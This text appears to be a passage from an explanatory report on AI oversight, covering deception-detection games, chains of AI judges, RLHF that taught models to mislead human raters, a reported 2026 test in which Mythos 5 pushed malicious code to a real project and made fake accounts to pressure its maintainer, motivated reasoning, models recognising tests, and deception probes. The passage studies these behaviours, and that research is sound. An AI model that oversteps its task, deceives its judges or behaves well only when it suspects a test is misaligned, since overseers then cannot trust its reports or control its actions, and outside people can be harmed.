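| Backdoor Code | Deceivers improved, detectors hardly did | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Detectors improved, deceivers hardly did | 9.4% |

Deceivers' cleverness does not fully explain the detectors' poor success rates. In Wargames, a deceiver's rating hardly depended on its general ability, so a weak detector would have done about as badly against a weak deceiver. In three of the four games, extra ability helped detectors more than deceivers. The exception was Backdoor Code, where stronger models won more often because more of their sabotaged programs worked well enough to pass the ordinary tests, not because they were better at hiding flaws.

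These results fit the error-rate claim better than the parity claim, because the same gap in ability had very different effects in different games. However, the models deceived only because the researchers told them to, and many of the hidden flaws would have been obvious to a person. The models also date from early 2025 or earlier, and the strongest models are now far more capable, so the trends may no longer hold.

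### Chains of judges

Engels and colleagues calculated the success rates in the table from the trends rather than measuring them directly. They assumed that people would use the best possible chain of judges, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every check has to succeed, because a deceiver that passes one check becomes the judge in the next.

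Whether a chain helps depends on which side has the advantage when both are equally capable. Suppose that the final model is 1,000 points above the first judge in general ability, and that game ratings rise one for one with general ability. The formulas then give these chances that every check succeeds:

| Number of checks | Detector 800 points ahead at equal ability | Neither side ahead at equal ability |
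|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 72% | 0.3% |
| 6 | 86% | Less than 0.1% |

When the detector has an 800-point advantage, it can still succeed against a somewhat stronger opponent, so dividing the gap into small steps helps a great deal. If neither side has an advantage, the detector is more likely to fail than succeed at each check, and adding checks only creates more chances to fail. Equal ability is therefore not enough to make a chain reliable, because the task must also favour the judge.

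The calculation treats the checks as independent, which they may not be. If the first judge misses a certain kind of deception, a similar model may miss it too.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Earlier calculations showed that pooling weak judgments works only if the judges make different mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues examined whether AI judges do. They measured the similarity of two models by how much their mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. One of their AI judges marked about 8,700 answers from each of 38 models.

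Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, after controlling for those models' accuracy. They also found that models' mistakes tend to become more alike as the models become more capable. A developer who replaces a panel of weak judges with a panel of strong ones may therefore get fewer errors from each judge but less benefit from having several.

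Two judges that each miss 20% of fake solutions will both miss 4% if their errors are independent, but 12% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Correlated errors are less of a problem when people judge an AI, because their mistakes probably differ more from the AI's, but people can check far fewer answers.

### Training a stronger model

A judge's mistakes can do more damage in training, where they affect what a model learns. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by training strong models on answers from much weaker ones. On a set of language tasks, GPT-4 usually did better than its supervisor, a model about as capable as GPT-2. Its performance was typically about halfway between the supervisor's and that of a GPT-4 trained on correct answers. When the researchers encouraged GPT-4 to keep its own answer if it was confident, it performed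 almost as well as GPT-3.5.

The strong model could do this because it had already learned a lot about the tasks, so the weak supervisor only had to indicate the desired behavior. Goel and colleagues later found that such gains depend heavily on whether the supervisor and the strong model have learned different things. This supports the hope that training can draw on ideas a model has already learned from human writing, perhaps including the idea of caring about people.

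But the student improved much less when it learned to predict which chatbot answers people would prefer, a task much closer to how developers train models to behave well. Burns and colleagues also warned that a more capable model might learn to predict and copy its supervisor's mistakes. It would then score better than a model that gave the correct answer.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found evidence of a similar problem with human judges. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's ratings to guide a model's training. The study's subjects had three to ten minutes to check each answer to a reading question or programming problem. After RLHF, the models persuaded people more often but were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted, which corresponds to the false-acceptance rate, *m*,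 rose by 24 percentage points for reading questions and 18 for programs.

In Engels and colleagues' Backdoor Code game, by contrast, greater general ability did not make hidden flaws harder to spot. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but one possible reason for the difference is that Wen and colleagues trained their models for approval. A model trained to win approval from people like its judges may be more likely to mislead them than one that is only more capable.

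### An attack during a test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was evaluating the hacking skills of Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, by having it try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the Institute had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of the 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations.

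In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attack caused no real-world harm.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers edited Mythos 5's summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and outside the task. Yet it continued the attack in every run, even after 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked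 in 3 of 25 runs.

Someone who had only interviewed Mythos 5 would therefore have judged it much too favourably. Its answers showed that it could recognise the harm, but they were a poor predictor of what it would do during a difficult task.

When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 also gave many bad arguments that he or she was not. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project, although many human programmers use such assistants. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the world was artificial. Every clearly invalid argument that Järviniemi and colleagues identified favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching conclusions that let them finish a task. They had little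 information about the training, so their evidence for this cause is indirect.

Such reasoning resembles the excuses of people who avoid finding out whether their choices hurt someone. It can also mislead a judge who reads it. After a similar incident of its own, Anthropic concluded that its monitoring system would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model's reasoning made the attack look harmless.

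### Better motives or better recognition of tests

Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges to find out how common such attacks are. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge, and examined the reasons it gave when it did not.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for not attacking |
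|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
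| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |

The attack rate alone can be misleading. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have a rate of zero, but the reasons GPT-5.5 gave were mostly practical obstacles, so it might attack if doing so were easier. OpenAI's later, more capable models attacked more often. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because its reasoning described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs, and it might act differently if it took the targets to be real.

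Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 attacked much less, but they also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, a test of whether they would behave as intended. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. The drop in attacks therefore may not mean that the later models had better motives.

A model with better motives would attack less whether or not anyone was testing it. If it was also more capable, it would notice more signs that the scenario was artificial and become more suspicious. A model with the same motives as Mythos 5 that was better at recognizing tests would produce the same results in the simulation, but might still attack a real person. The results therefore fit either better motives or better test recognition, and Järviniemi and colleagues do not confidently attribute the improvement to either one. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used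 Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the Institute disagree about the cause.

Suppose that a model never attacks when it suspects a test and otherwise attacks in 60% of runs, as Mythos 5 did. It would have to suspect a test in 99.5% of runs to bring its overall rate down to 0.3%. This rough calculation suggests that test recognition is unlikely to be the whole explanation unless it happened in almost every run.

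The models may have recognised the test more often than their written reasoning suggests. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of alignment 45% of the time, though it had raised that possibility unprompted in only 2% of runs. The question may have prompted the idea, but a model can also recognise a test without writing that it has. In December 2026, the Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models in general were becoming harder to oversee.

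To tell the two explanations apart, developers need evidence of how a model behaves when it does not suspect a test, either from ordinary use or from tests it can't distinguish from ordinary use.

### How much to trust a passed test

Opus 5.5 made no attack in 300 runs. If it attacked in 1% of such tests and the runs were independent, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing no attacks. This is good evidence that Opus 5.5 rarely attacks in these simulations, but more runs of the same kind would provide little evidence about how it acts elsewhere. The same applies to *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, in which Souly, Kirk and colleagues gave four earlier models the chance to sabotage safety research at an AI company and found no confirmed sabotage.

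Developers have to make broader judgments from such evidence. Anthropic judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this judgment for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, people were relying more on the models' limited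 capabilities than on their own ability to judge them, and that protection will weaken as models improve.

Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and also agreed that the risk was very low, but found parts of the argument weak. METR was partly reassured because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, though a model waiting for a better opportunity would have the same record.

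Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled method for measuring whether AI systems would try to undermine human control. Companies report alignment test results, but outsiders find it hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on the tests.

Judges still catch failures. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. The tests successfully found a problem in one of the most capable models in the world, and the company acted on it. This shows that *m* is below 1 for such tests, but not how far below, because nobody can count the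 failures they missed.

How much to trust a model that passes also depends on how often training produces badly motivated models. Suppose that tests catch 80% of badly motivated models and pass every good one. If training produces equal numbers of good and bad models, about 17% of those that pass will be bad. If nine in ten models are bad, about 64% of those that pass will be. People who disagree about how easily training produces caring should therefore disagree about how likely a model that passes is to be bad.

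### Looking inside the model

Judges could improve without becoming cleverer if they could tell from a model's internal workings whether it is being honest. The simplest tool for this is a probe, a formula that turns the numbers inside the model as it writes an answer into a score. Researchers choose the formula by comparing those numbers when the model is honest and when it is deceptive.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research used simple examples of honesty and deception to build probes for Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta language model. They then tested the probes on more complicated cases, such as the model concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety test. The best probe caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary conversations.

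If those rates held generally, the probe would accept honest answers at least about 20 times as often as deceptive ones, compared with about 1.15 times for human judges in lie-detection experiments. The probe has no understanding of insider trading or anything else, so it clearly illustrates that discernment does not require equal intelligence. But Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did not consider it reliable enough to be a robust defence, and the model they tested is far weaker than the leading models of 2026.

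A probe for lies may also miss a model that misleads people without lying. Probing had worked on models that other researchers deliberately trained to behave badly, but it did not work when Wen and colleagues tried it on the models that had learned to give persuasive wrong answers. Motivated reasoning could cause the same problem. If Mythos 5's internal state represented the maintainer as simulated, even a perfect lie detector would not have flagged the model for saying so.

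Researchers can also change a model's internal state to see what its good behaviour depends on. In 2025 tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic suppressed some of the internal patterns linked to recognising a test, and in some cases the model then misbehaved more. Such experiments can help show whether a model behaves better because its motives have improved or because it has become better at recognising tests, provided that researchers have found all the patterns that matter.

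To find out whether a model cares, judges need to know what it is trying to achieve as well as whether it is lying. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested directly whether judges can discover a model's aim. They trained a model to pursue high scores by exploiting errors in the systems that grade AI answers, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and its training data discovered the hidden aim, but the fourth, which could only question the model, did not.

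The teams knew there was something to find, and Marks and colleagues had planted a single aim that could be described in a sentence. An aim that arose by accident in ordinary training might be vaguer, vary between situations and leave less evidence in the training data.
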